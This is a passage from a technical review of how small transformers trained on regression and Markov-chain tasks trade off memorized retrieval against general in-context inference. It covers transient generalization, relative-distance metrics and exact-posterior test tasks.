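$$\hat\pi\approx\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training raises ϑ whenever circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit b does. Each circuit's updates are also scaled by its share of the mixture, so the circuit with the larger share improves faster. A small early lead can grow until one circuit has nearly all the weight, even if the other would eventually have been better. Under this account, a network structured as a blend can still finish training with a single strategy.

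This doesn't contradict the weighted fits, which describe one network at a time. The two kinds of evidence also seem to concern different boundaries. The 64 runs divided by whether transition inference formed, which happens abruptly if it happens at all. The later return from transition inference to retrieval is gradual within a run, so a blend is more plausible in a network partway through that return.

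### Storing some tasks and not others

Gibson and colleagues also measured storage separately for each training chain. They took the network's loss on sequences from that chain and subtracted the loss of transition inference on the same sequences. A network that had learned only a general procedure could not consistently beat transition inference, so a clearly negative difference indicates that the network has stored something about that chain.

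Small biases in a network's predictions could also produce negative scores. To estimate their size, Gibson and colleagues trained three networks on an unlimited supply of chains, so there was no fixed set to memorize, and scored them on 10,000 chains. The scores had a mean and a standard deviation of about 0.001. The researchers therefore counted a chain as memorized only if its score was below −0.001. A small share of chains would still fall below this threshold by chance, but removing it changed the slope of the result but not its general shape.

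The share of memorized chains followed an S-shaped curve over training. Because training was too short for some networks to level off, Gibson and colleagues fitted such a curve to each network and used the value at which it levelled off. The networks could memorize essentially all the chains up to about 256. Beyond that, the share they memorized fell steadily as chains were added. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains, close to a separate estimate of 7,000 based on how long networks took to return to retrieval.

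Both figures are extrapolations, but the finding of partial storage doesn't depend on them. That finding changes how to interpret an intermediate training loss. A network trained on 1,000 chains may do better than inference on average because it has stored some chains well, rather than because it gives retrieval a moderate weight everywhere. The score doesn't measure how completely the network has stored a chain, because a rough version of the chain's table, or one that several similar chains share, could be enough to beat transition inference.

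Partial storage also affects the choice of reference predictor. The usual retrieval predictor has all M training tasks in its prior. If a network has stored only 300 of 1,000 training chains, a fairer reference predictor would have a prior with those 300 chains and some general distribution for the rest. The weight on retrieval would then differ between training chains, which neither of the published weighted models allows.

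### Whether a good fit reveals separate strategies

One objection to the weighted fits is that they describe only outputs, and a network can produce the outputs of a weighted average without computing the quantities being averaged. The smoothed predictor is an example. After five examples with slope 0.2, the cloud around +1 gave an estimate of 0.47, which equals one third of the stored slope plus two thirds of the least-squares estimate. The predictor applies one formula and contains no separate retriever or least-squares learner.

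This example would fail the fits described above because its weights change with the context. After 20 examples, the stored slope has a weight of one ninth. A fixed set of weights that worked at all context lengths would be evidence against this kind of explanation, but only if the data could reveal a change in the weights.

Such fits often could not distinguish a network that blends retrieval with general inference from one that switches between them. Suppose a network uses retrieval alone on a share q of its sequences and general inference alone on the rest. If the average squared gap between the two predictors is g in both groups, the best-fitting weight on retrieval is q, and the remaining error is q(1 − q)g. With q at one half, the fit would look like an equal blend and leave an error of g/4, which is hard to detect when g is small. In eight-dimensional regression with noise variance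 0.25, ridge's squared error in estimating the vector after 32 examples is about 0.09, compared with an average squared length of 8. So on a training task, g is only about 1% of the variance, and an R² of 0.99 at that context length would not separate a blend from a switch. Short contexts and held-out tasks separate them much better, so the held-out predictions of Park and colleagues are stronger evidence than a close fit on training tasks.

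Even an exact match between a network's outputs and one predictor would not show which circuit produced them, because the same type of circuit can produce the outputs of either strategy. Gibson and colleagues found that retrieval and transition inference normally use different circuits. They then built a reduced network with only the retrieval type of circuit, which summarizes the context in a task vector and decodes a prediction from it. With few chains, this network retrieved. With very many chains and a task vector with about as many dimensions as the transition table has entries, it approached the performance of transition inference.

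Some evidence from inside the networks suggests that the strategies are distinct. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains' transition tables from individual neurons when a network was in a retrieval phase, but not when it was in the transition-inference phase. However, one strategy or the other dominated each network they compared. For a network near the boundary, the direct test of blending would be to disable the retrieval circuit and see whether the output moves to the general prediction by the amount that the fitted weight implies.

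## How strategies replace one another during training

A network whose predictions fall between retrieval and ridge regression may not have finished training. Its mixture of strategies would then be temporary, and any description of the network would depend on when the experimenter stopped training it. Testing this requires training the network longer on the same tasks and checking which way its predictions move.

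### More data on the same tasks

Raventós and colleagues kept the training vectors for their eight-dimensional regression networks fixed and raised the batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and then 1,024, which quadrupled the data from each task. Since the retrieval predictor has the lowest possible training loss, one would expect more data to move the network toward retrieval at every M.

Below the threshold, with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, more data moved the networks' predictions away from ridge regression, both on training tasks and on new ones. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge on both. The network trained on 1,024 tasks, which fell between the two predictors on the path test, was therefore probably still in transition.

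Doubling the number of training steps had much the same effect as doubling the batch size, and halving one while doubling the other left the networks' behaviour unchanged. Their behaviour therefore seems to depend on the total number of training sequences. Raventós and colleagues infer that with unlimited data per task, the gradual change from retrieval to ridge would become a sudden jump at the threshold. This is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because the networks on either side of the threshold were moving in opposite directions.

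Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks above the threshold were also moving toward retrieval, only more slowly. They trained their smaller network, whose threshold lies between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for up to two million steps, or about a billion sequences. With up to 1,024 tasks, the distance to ridge on new tasks fell to a minimum and then rose. The step at which the minimum occurred grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. With more than 1,024 tasks, the distance was still falling after two million steps, well past the minimum expected from this trend.

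So the turn toward retrieval does not just keep coming later by the same rule. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weakened by their learning rate, which declined to zero by the end of each run, so the last steps could hardly change the network.

### Generalization that fades

Transient generalization is good performance on held-out tasks that appears during training and later fades. Panwar and colleagues called it "forgetting" and gave an early account of it for regression. They repeated Raventós and colleagues' experiment using from 2 to about a million tasks and tracked the loss on new tasks throughout training.

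With up to 8 training tasks, the networks never generalized. With 16 to 64, they generalized somewhat and kept that ability. With 128 to 2,048, the loss on new tasks fell to ridge's level and then gradually rose, ending between the levels of ridge and retrieval. With 4,096 or more, the loss reached ridge's level and stayed there.

Generalization faded at exactly the task counts where the final networks matched neither reference predictor. This is good evidence that these networks were still shifting from one strategy to another. Panwar and colleagues also report that forgetting grew in proportion to the input dimension and that the effect persisted when the training settings changed.

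### Training paths that bend toward ridge

A loss curve shows how well a network predicts, but not which predictor it resembles during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tracked the predictions directly. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on 23 different numbers of tasks, from 1 to 2¹⁵, and one more transformer on an unlimited supply of tasks. The regression problem again had eight dimensions and 16 examples, but half the noise variance. Every run started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step. The learning rate rose for the first third of training and then stayed constant.

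Each larger task set contained all the vectors of the smaller ones, so one vector was a training task for every network with a fixed set. This allowed a fair comparison. Carroll and colleagues saved each network about 2,200 times during training and recorded its predictions on 512 sequences from this shared task. With 16 predictions per sequence, each saved network was represented by a list of 8,192 numbers.

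They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the lists from all the runs together. The first direction mostly tracked how far training had reduced the loss. The second correlated with the difference between retrieval and ridge, although the analysis used neither predictor as input. Predictions made after two to four examples contributed most to this second direction, as expected, because the two predictors differ most when the context is short.

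Plotted in these two directions, networks trained on very few tasks went straight to retrieval. As the number of tasks rose, the paths bent further toward ridge before turning back to end at retrieval. From 362 tasks upward, the paths went straight to ridge and stayed there. The loss on new tasks gave a similar picture:

| Training tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Predictor matched at the end |
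| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2,570 | Retrieval |
| 64 | 9,200 | Retrieval |
| 128 | 14,700 | Retrieval |
| 256 | 29,700 | Neither |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

Only the networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two predictors, and only their training loss was still falling, very slowly, when training stopped. So it is hard to argue that behavior between the two predictors is a stable strategy in this set-up.

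The bends need to be interpreted with some caution, because principal component analysis can produce smooth bends even from a random walk, and the two directions covered only 27.5% of the variation. Carroll and colleagues treat the bends as meaningful because they coincide with turns in the loss on new tasks, which the analysis did not use. The bends also appear on a training task, where retrieval is the better predictor, so the networks passed through a ridge-like stage in their ordinary behaviour and not only on unfamiliar inputs.

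The threshold here was at least 45 times lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found for the same number of dimensions. Their network had eight narrow layers instead of two wide ones, and they located the threshold by adding data instead of by looking at where training ended. Task counts from one study therefore don't apply to another, even when the regression problem is nearly the same.

### Why generalization comes first

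Retrieval wins eventually in these runs because it has the lower training loss. The harder part is to explain why a network would learn ridge regression at all on the way there. Carroll and colleagues propose a tradeoff between loss and complexity that shifts during training, much like the one in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. Their version comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers Bayesian inference over the weights of models such as neural networks. After n training samples, the log of the odds of ridge against retrieval is approximately

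$$\log\frac{p_n(\text{ridge})}{p_n(\text{retrieval})}\approx(\lambda_{\text{retrieval}}-\lambda_{\text{ridge}})\log n-(\ell_{\text{ridge}}-\ell_{\text{retrieval}})\,n.$$

Here ℓ is the loss of each solution and λ is its local learning coefficient, roughly the number of parameters that need precise values. If retrieval is more complex but more accurate, the first term favours ridge and the second favours retrieval. The second term grows faster with the number of samples, so retrieval is eventually preferred. For illustration, with a complexity difference of 50, the preference switches after about 54,500 samples if the loss difference is 0.01, and after about 117,000 if it is 0.005. Adding training tasks should delay the switch, because it both makes retrieval more complex and brings its loss closer to ridge's.

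To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the trained networks by measuring how much the loss rose when they perturbed the weights. For networks that ended at retrieval, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and passed ridge's value at about the task count where transient generalization began, which fits the account. However, the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising at 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated retrieval. The researchers also could not measure retrieval's complexity above the threshold, because no network reached retrieval there. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the formula is at best an analogy for training.

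Turnbull and Simon give a more direct derivation for kernel machines. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with its training inputs, using a fixed similarity measure, so it cannot develop new internal features or circuits. Yet as the amount of data grows, it goes through the same sequence, learning the average training task first, then an approximation of ridge regression, and finally retrieval. Its loss on new tasks is lowest at the end of the second phase.

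This happens because these machines learn simple polynomials of the input before complicated ones. The two-slope example shows why this leads to generalization. For the slopes −1 and +1, the retrieval estimate is tanh(4s), where s is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ over the context. The simplest useful approximation is a constant times s. For five examples from the training tasks, the best constant is about 0.14. On the held-out slope of 0.2, where s is 1, this rule gives 0.14, compared with 0.19 for ridge and 0.999 for retrieval.

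The crude rule generalizes because it responds in proportion to the data, whatever the slope. It predicts a target by multiplying xᵢ, yᵢ and the current input, which makes it a polynomial of degree three. Higher-degree terms supply the S-shape of tanh and pull the estimate toward −1 or +1. A machine that has learned only the low-degree part can solve new slopes, though it was never trained to, because it has learned retrieval incompletely.

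The low-degree terms generally depend on the mean and covariance of the training vectors, while the higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the set. Turnbull and Simon therefore removed those details while keeping the number of tasks the same, and report that this substantially delayed memorization in transformers too. They conclude that generalization depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a Gaussian, not on how many there are. That conclusion may be too strong, since a larger random sample usually resembles its source more closely, but the result does show that M is a proxy for another property of the training tasks.

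The experiments with kernel machines used up to 50,000 training contexts, and the curves beyond that, out to 10¹² contexts, come from theory. The theory predicts that every kernel machine eventually memorizes. However, a kernel machine can use all its training examples when it predicts, so its capacity grows with the data. A transformer has a fixed number of weights and might run out of capacity.

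The order is not universal. In grokking, networks trained on modular arithmetic first memorize their training examples and only later find a rule that covers the rest. Carroll and colleagues note that their tradeoff does not explain this case as it stands, because the later solution is simpler than the earlier one. But the two solutions in grokking have equal training loss, whereas ridge regression has a higher training loss than retrieval.

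### Two limits for Markov chains

In the Markov chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, generalization was transient in networks trained on between about 94 and about 7,000 chains. All the networks began with state inference, which predicts from how often each state has occurred. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains moved to state retrieval and then gradually to transition retrieval, and never learned to estimate transitions for a new chain. Those trained on between about 94 and about 7,000 chains abruptly learned transition inference, the best general strategy, but later replaced it with transition retrieval.

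Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower limit on the number of chains to a race between transition inference and memorization. Transition inference takes about the same number of training steps to appear however many chains there are, but memorization takes longer as chains are added. Two interventions support this explanation. The limit roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of one part of the inference circuit without changing what the network could compute, and it rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving a later layer the identity of the active chain.

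The upper limit is harder to establish because training loss kept declining slowly in networks with many chains, so any of them might have switched eventually. Gibson and colleagues therefore timed the switch where they could see it. They counted the steps from the first appearance of transition inference until the training loss fell below that of an ideal transition-inference predictor, a sign that the network had stored something about its training chains. The waiting time grew with the number of chains K, approximately as

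$$\Delta\tau_K\propto(K^*-K)^{-2},$$

with a small linear correction. The best fit put K\* at about 7,000. Under this formula, halving the distance to the limit makes the wait four times as long, and at the limit the wait becomes infinite. The estimate of about 5,000 from the share of memorized chains gives some support.

To explain the limit, Gibson and colleagues measured how many training chains their reduced network, which has only the retrieval type of circuit, could learn before it stopped outperforming transition inference on those chains. This maximum rose roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, as long as the vector was smaller than a full transition table. Removing one hidden layer from the part of the network that turns the task vector into a prediction reduced the maximum by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that builds the task vector made almost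 no difference. The network therefore seems to reach its limit in recalling what each chain does before it reaches its limit in telling the chains apart.

### Whether generalization can be permanent

The studies disagree about what happens with many tasks. Above their threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw longer training only improve generalization. Gibson and colleagues infer that generalization is permanent too, but only above a limit set by the network's capacity. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues implies that it is never permanent. In that formula, the network is halfway between the two strategies when the loss term and the complexity term are equal, which happens after

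$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{retrieval}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{general}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

steps. More tasks make retrieval more complex, which raises the numerator, and reduce its advantage in loss, which lowers the denominator. N\* therefore rises quickly with M, and Wurgaft and colleagues predict that it rises faster than in proportion. But it stays finite for every finite M. A network trained on a million tasks would drift toward retrieval too slowly for anyone to notice, but it would get there.

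The formula assumes that the network can implement the exact retrieval predictor at any M, with a penalty for complexity. This conclusion depends on that assumption, which the formula can't be used to test. If a network of a given size can't represent retrieval well enough to beat ridge, more training won't help. Gibson and colleagues have the best evidence for such a limit, but they extrapolated it. Over the range they measured, a waiting time that becomes infinite at 7,000 chains could look the same as one that only rises very steeply.

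For regression, the evidence on capacity is mixed. Carroll and colleagues found slightly lower thresholds in smaller networks, but Raventós and colleagues found that widening their larger network did not change its threshold. In Carroll and colleagues' study, retrieval among 256 tasks would require storing only 2,048 numbers in a network with 2.65 million parameters. The network would also have to compare the context with 256 vectors, but it would be surprising if it lacked the capacity.

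Carroll and colleagues consider other reasons why networks above the threshold stay at ridge, but leave the question open. Training may have been too short, although their networks with 362 to 724 tasks reached their lowest loss on new tasks within the first 40,000 steps and still had not moved to retrieval 110,000 steps later. The networks may also have lost the ability to change. Late in training, the complexity estimate fell in all the runs, and earlier work on a similar transformer found that many of its weights collapsed to zero during such a fall. If this makes later learning harder, a network that reaches ridge too late could be stuck there, even though it has the capacity for retrieval and retrieval would lower its loss.

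Longer runs with a constant learning rate would help if they tracked when a network's loss first falls below ridge's on training tasks but not on new ones. Distance to ridge is a poor guide to memorization, because a network can still be improving its approximation of ridge while it begins to memorize a few tasks. Repeating the measurement for many values of M and several network sizes would show whether the delay has an upper limit and whether that limit changes with capacity.

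Another experiment could test whether networks fail to retrieve because they cannot represent retrieval or because training does not lead them to it. A researcher could train a network above the threshold while telling it which task is active, as Gibson and colleagues did, then gradually withdraw the hint and continue ordinary training. If the network kept retrieving, with a lower loss than ridge, limited capacity could not be what keeps ordinary networks at ridge. If it returned to ridge, a capacity limit would become more likely, though the network might also have relied on the hint and never learned to recognize the tasks without it.

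## Testing with held-out tasks and Bayes-optimal baselines

Most of the findings so far come from comparing a network with the retrieval predictor and the generalizing predictor, on both training and held-out tasks, and inferring its strategy from the predictor it resembles. This works well if the two predictors disagree and the network follows one of them. If they nearly agree, or if the network follows some other strategy, the results can appear to strongly support the wrong conclusion.

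### The procedure

For regression with a fixed set of tasks, the steps are:

1. Draw M vectors from a known distribution, save them, and train the network only on fresh sequences from those vectors.
2. Compute both reference predictors. Retrieval needs the saved vectors and the noise variance, while ridge regression needs only the distribution and the noise variance.
3. Generate test sequences with new inputs and new noise, some from the saved vectors and some from newly drawn ones.
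4. Record the losses of the network and of both predictors, separately for each source of tasks and each context length.
5. Compare the predictions themselves on the same sequences.
6. Repeat for several values of M, stages of training and random seeds.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested each network on 500 sequences from training tasks and 500 from new tasks. For classification, they also used a version in which no copy of the query item appears in the context. A network that has stored the labels can still answer, but one that copies labels from the context has nothing to copy. This version is useful because the two reference predictors give different predictions on it.

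Step 2 sometimes has no exact solution. For vectors from a Laplace distribution, Raventós and colleagues approximated the generalizing predictor with a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. This substitute makes its own errors, so a network that differs from it could be closer to the true optimum. Goddard and colleagues could not solve the integrals for a spherical cap, so they used the cap vector nearest to the true vector. The Bayes-optimal estimate approaches this vector as the context grows. With a shorter context, it averages over many vectors and can be closer to the true vector than any vector in the cap.

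### What equal losses show

Two predictors with the same loss can make very different predictions. If the true slope is 0.2, estimates of 0 and 0.4 both have a squared error of 0.04 beyond the noise, but the squared difference between them is 0.16, four times as large as either error.

Equal losses are conclusive only when the loss is the lowest possible. Let f be the network's prediction and f\* the Bayes-optimal prediction for the tasks being tested. The formula for squared error given at the start then implies

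$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-f^*)^2\big],$$

because both losses contain the same variance term, which cancels. A network that exactly matches the retrieval predictor's loss on training tasks must therefore make the same predictions there, and the same goes for ridge on held-out tasks. But even a loss only 0.01 above the minimum allows predictions that typically differ by 0.1.

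The losses alone do not show how close the network is to ridge regression on training tasks, or to retrieval on held-out tasks. Measuring this requires comparing the network's predictions with those of each method. The comparison with ridge regression on training tasks would expose a network that retrieves a stored vector for those tasks and fits a new one for others. On held-out tasks, such a network would look just like ridge regression.

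In Wurgaft and colleagues' classification experiments with 16-dimensional items, the memorizing and generalizing predictors had nearly the same loss on training sequences when there were few training tasks. The networks' predictions were nevertheless very close to those of the memorizing predictor. The formula for predicting the weight on each strategy depends on the difference in loss, and it underestimated memorization in this case. They corrected it by multiplying the estimated code size of the generalizing predictor by five, a change they describe as heuristic.

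### Mean squared difference and relative distance

The mean squared difference between two predictors f and g is

$$\Delta(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(S_k)-g(S_k)\big)^2\right],$$

where K is the number of predictions in a sequence, d is the dimension, and S_k is the context for prediction k. The expectation runs over test sequences from either training tasks or held-out tasks. Dividing by d makes problems of different dimensions comparable, because the average squared length of the task vectors is d. Raventós and colleagues used this measure to compare their networks with each baseline.

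A network can be close to both baselines at once. To measure which one is closer, Wurgaft and colleagues defined relative distance:

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\Delta(f,f_{\text{ridge}})-\Delta(f,f_{\text{retrieval}})}{\Delta(f_{\text{ridge}},f_{\text{retrieval}})}\right).$$

The score is 0 for a network identical to ridge and 1 for one identical to retrieval. When the predictions are probabilities, a symmetrized KL divergence replaces Δ. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the score assumes the network lies on a line between the two predictors. When it doesn't, the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they clip it to that range.

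Some algebra shows what the score measures. Write the network's prediction as the closest blend of the two baselines plus a remainder, with weight t on retrieval. Let G be the mean squared difference between the baselines and E the mean square of the remainder, scaled in the same way. Then

$$\Delta(f,f_{\text{ridge}})=t^2G+E,\qquad \Delta(f,f_{\text{retrieval}})=(1-t)^2G+E.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves (2t − 1)G, so relative distance equals t, the weight on retrieval in the best-fitting blend. It does not depend on E, which measures how badly that blend fits.

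In an extreme case, the cut-off gives a network that always answers zero the same score as a perfect ridge regression. On a training task with slope 1, after five examples, retrieval estimates the slope as 1.00 and ridge regression estimates it as 0.95. The constant network scores −20, which the cut-off raises to 0.

Wurgaft and colleagues guard against this by measuring the error of the best blend and excluding the early part of training, before that error nears its minimum. This removes networks that still answer with a constant. But their threshold depends on each setting's minimum, so it shows when the fit has stopped improving, not whether the fit is good. Reporting E next to the score would show both.

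The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks for 100,000 steps, the distances to both predictors shrank, but the distance to the memorizing predictor shrank faster, so relative distance rose. They argue that this refutes the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor.

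Both observations can be true of the same network. Suppose t rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while E falls from 0.10 to 0.02, with G fixed at 1. The squared distance to ridge then falls from 0.11 to 0.06, and the squared distance to retrieval falls from 0.91 to 0.66. The network is becoming more precise while shifting toward retrieval.

### The pattern each strategy should produce

No single comparison identifies a strategy, but each strategy produces a different pattern of results across all the comparisons. The table gives the expected results for regression. "Between" refers to tasks on a path from one training vector to another.

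| Strategy | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Between training tasks | As the context grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure memorization | Good only if the query reveals the task | Poor | Poor | No change |
| Retrieval | Matches the retrieval predictor | Poor unless a training task is close | High error in the middle | Improves on training tasks; settles on the nearest one for new tasks |
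| Smoothed retrieval | Slightly worse than retrieval | Between retrieval and ridge | Some error in the middle | Approaches ridge on every task |
| Combining stored tasks | Good | Good if some mixture of stored tasks fits | Low error | Improves wherever a mixture fits |
| Family-limited learning | Good | Good only inside the family | Low error if the path stays inside the family | Improves inside the family; levels off outside it |
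| Fixed blend | Between retrieval and ridge | Between retrieval and ridge | Some error in the middle | Levels off above ridge's error on new tasks |
| Switching by fit | Close to retrieval | Close to ridge | Low error once the stored tasks clearly don't fit | Chooses more reliably |
| General learning | Matches ridge | Matches ridge | Low error | Improves on every task |

The table has no row for partial storage because its results match different rows for different training tasks. In linear regression, combining stored tasks is also hard to distinguish from general learning.

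### A smoothed predictor that scores like a blend

Smoothed retrieval and a fixed blend have similar rows in the table, and relative distance can confuse them completely. Take the one-dimensional example again, with stored slopes of −1 and +1, clouds of variance 0.1 around them, and a true slope of 0.2. After five examples, retrieval estimates 1.00, ridge 0.19 and the smoothed predictor 0.42. The relative distance of the smoothed predictor is

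$$\frac{0.42-0.19}{1.00-0.19}\approx 0.29.$$

A blend of 29% retrieval and 71% ridge also estimates 0.42 and has the same score. In one dimension, any estimate between the two baselines equals some blend of them, so the remainder E is zero and gives no warning. The difference appears only at other context lengths:

| Examples | Smoothed estimate | Blend estimate | Smoothed relative distance | Blend relative distance |
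| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The smoothed predictor's estimate approaches the new slope, while the blend's estimate moves away from it and settles about 0.23 too high. A researcher who tested only contexts of five examples could not tell which of the two a network resembled.

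Even when a researcher pools several lengths, a blend can fit the estimates closely and still get the trend wrong. If one blend is fitted to the smoothed estimates after 5 and 20 examples, the best weight on retrieval is about 20%, which gives estimates of 0.35 and 0.36. These miss the smoothed estimates by only 0.07, and the mean squared error is less than 1% of the squared gap between the baselines. But the smoothed estimate falls by 0.14 between 5 and 20 examples, while the blend's estimate stays almost level.

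Relative distance is much more useful when plotted against context length. A fixed blend gives a flat line. For the smoothed predictor, relative distance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n on long contexts, where n is the number of examples. A network that switches by Bayes' rule also moves toward ridge on a new task, but its weight on retrieval falls exponentially. These two curves might be hard to tell apart when the networks are noisy and the contexts are short.

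### Baselines that nearly agree

As the training tasks become denser, the retrieval predictor approaches the generalizing one. The denominator of relative distance shrinks, so small errors in the network have large effects on the score. For the training slope of 1, the baselines differ by 0.048 after five examples. A network that implements ridge regression with an error of 0.024 in the direction of retrieval would score 0.5 and look like an equal blend of the two predictors.

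Distances between task vectors suggest that retrieval and ridge still differed substantially at the high task diversities where the networks of Raventós and colleagues matched ridge. In eight dimensions, the squared distance from a held-out vector of typical length to its nearest training vector is about 4 with 64 training tasks, about 2 with 1,024 and still about 0.8 with 32,768. Retrieval's excess error on long contexts equals this squared distance, so even with 32,768 tasks it would be more than three times the noise variance of 0.25.

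### Held-out tasks close to training tasks

Some held-out tasks have a close neighbour in the training set. Retrieval does well on these, so an average over all held-out tasks makes it look more general than it is.

Sorting the held-out tasks by their distance δ to the nearest training vector avoids this problem. On a long context, retrieval has an excess squared error of δ², a fixed blend with weight p on retrieval has p²δ², and ridge has almost none. Plotting error against δ² should therefore give a line whose slope is the square of the weight on retrieval. In their path test, Raventós and colleagues similarly choose tasks by their position relative to training vectors.

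Performance on held-out tasks depends on how they differ from the training tasks, as well as on how far away they are. Goddard and colleagues trained networks on vectors of length 1 from a cap of the sphere and also tested them on shorter vectors from the same cap. Networks trained on caps of about 45° or wider could fit the shorter vectors, but performing well in every direction required a cap of about 120°. A network trained on a 60° cap would therefore pass a test with new lengths but do badly on one with new directions, so a held-out result means little unless the researcher states how the new tasks differ from the training tasks.

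### Averages over context length

The measure Δ averages over every position in a sequence, but the baselines may differ at only some of them. In the eight-dimensional regression experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, the noise variance was 8/256 (about 0.03). With so little noise, ridge regression nearly recovers a training vector after a dozen examples. In a context of 64 examples, about four-fifths of the positions therefore provide almost no evidence about which strategy the network uses on training tasks, and including them makes the average difference from either baseline look small.

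Averaging the error over context lengths can also hide differences. The 15° networks of Goddard and colleagues did better than least squares on short contexts and worse on long ones, so an average might have shown no difference. Their main results used only the last prediction in a context of 50 examples, so the advantage of specialization on short contexts became visible only when they plotted the error at each length.

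### Strategies missing from the comparison

Every comparison depends on the list of candidates. A network that has learned a narrow family, or one that predicts from state frequencies alone, will still be nearer to one of two baselines than to the other. A large remainder E shows that the list is incomplete but doesn't identify the missing candidate.

The obvious response is to add baselines, as Raventós and colleagues did with the smoothed predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that their analysis would extend easily to the four predictors for Markov chains, but have not tested this. Some methods depend less on having the right list of baselines. The shuffling test for Markov chains shows which statistics a network uses, and Carroll and colleagues found the contrast between retrieval and ridge by analyzing training paths, without using either as an input.

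### Tasks with exact posteriors and too many hypotheses to store

Researchers can also rule out retrieval by training a model on a new task in every sequence. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) did this with small transformers in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, using problems that have an exact formula for the posterior. They call these problems "Bayesian wind tunnels".

In one of them, each task matches the numbers from 1 to 20 with the same numbers in a random order, so that every input has its own output. The network sees some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. All the unused outputs are equally likely, so after k − 1 pairs the correct uncertainty is

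$$H(k)=\log_2(21-k)\ \text{bits}.$$

This is 4.32 bits at the start, 3.32 after ten pairs and 1 after eighteen. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible matchings. Training for 150,000 steps with 64 new sequences per step would cover fewer than ten million of them, so a network could not rely on having seen a test matching before.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the entropy (the average uncertainty) of the network's predictions with the exact value at every position. On 2,000 held-out matchings, a transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by 0.003 bits on average. A multilayer perceptron of similar size was off by 1.85 bits, so not every network passes the test. The transformer also followed the exact curve on individual sequences, so its low average error did not come from errors cancelling out.

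Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that matching entropy is still a weak criterion. When two outputs remain possible, a network that splits its probability equally between two wrong answers also has an entropy of 1 bit. They therefore computed the KL divergence from the exact posterior, which was 0.0008 nats for new inputs.

The paper's second problem uses hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and the network sees only symbols that depend on it. The paper reports a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences between the probabilities) of 0.018. These figures can't both be right, because a divergence that small allows an average distance of at most about 0.007. Even a distance of 0.018 would mean that the network misplaced less than 2% of the probability.

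On the hidden Markov problem, a model trained on contexts of 20 observations had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits at 30 observations and 0.029 bits at 50. The error rose smoothly past the training length, which is evidence that the model learned a procedure that works at any position. However, the precision depends heavily on the model. In the paper's comparison of architectures, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits at the training length, about 650 times as large.

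This problem is also weaker evidence about learning new tasks than the matching problem, because every sequence begins with a description of its transition and symbol probabilities. The network has to infer the hidden state but not the rule. On a third problem that does require inferring the rule, three-dimensional regression with six examples, the transformer's KL divergence was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for the multilayer perceptron.

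With no fixed list of training tasks, the network has no stored tasks that a held-out task could resemble, and there is no retrieval predictor whose predictions could converge with those of the generalizing one. Measuring each position separately avoids averaging over context lengths. However, the design cannot show which strategy a network would use if it could store its tasks. The test tasks also come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a network that works only on that family of tasks would still pass the test.

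A version with a fixed list of 1,000 matchings would restore the choice between retrieval and generalization. Three pairs would usually be enough to identify a training matching, because any other stored matching has only a 1 in 6,840 chance of agreeing with all three. Retrieval would then predict every remaining answer with certainty, while the generalizing predictor would still have 4.09 bits of uncertainty. Unlike in regression, the two baselines would disagree strongly for most of the context. The pairs would need some noise. Without it, a held-out matching would soon contradict every stored one, and the retrieval formula would divide zero by zero.

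Even an exact match with the posterior does not show how the network computes it. For a new input, the correct prediction depends only on which outputs have already been used, so a network could rule those out without learning which input each one belongs to. Repeated inputs would expose this shortcut. The paper's task description excludes repeated inputs, but its results include them and report a KL divergence below one millionth of a nat, so the transformer had evidently learned the pairs as well. An LSTM, which cannot look back at earlier inputs and must carry a running summary of them, came within 0.009 bits of the exact entropy on the matching problem, compared with 0.007 for the transformer in the same comparison. The two networks produced nearly the same uncertainty at each position but almost certainly computed it differently.

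## Evidence from inside the network

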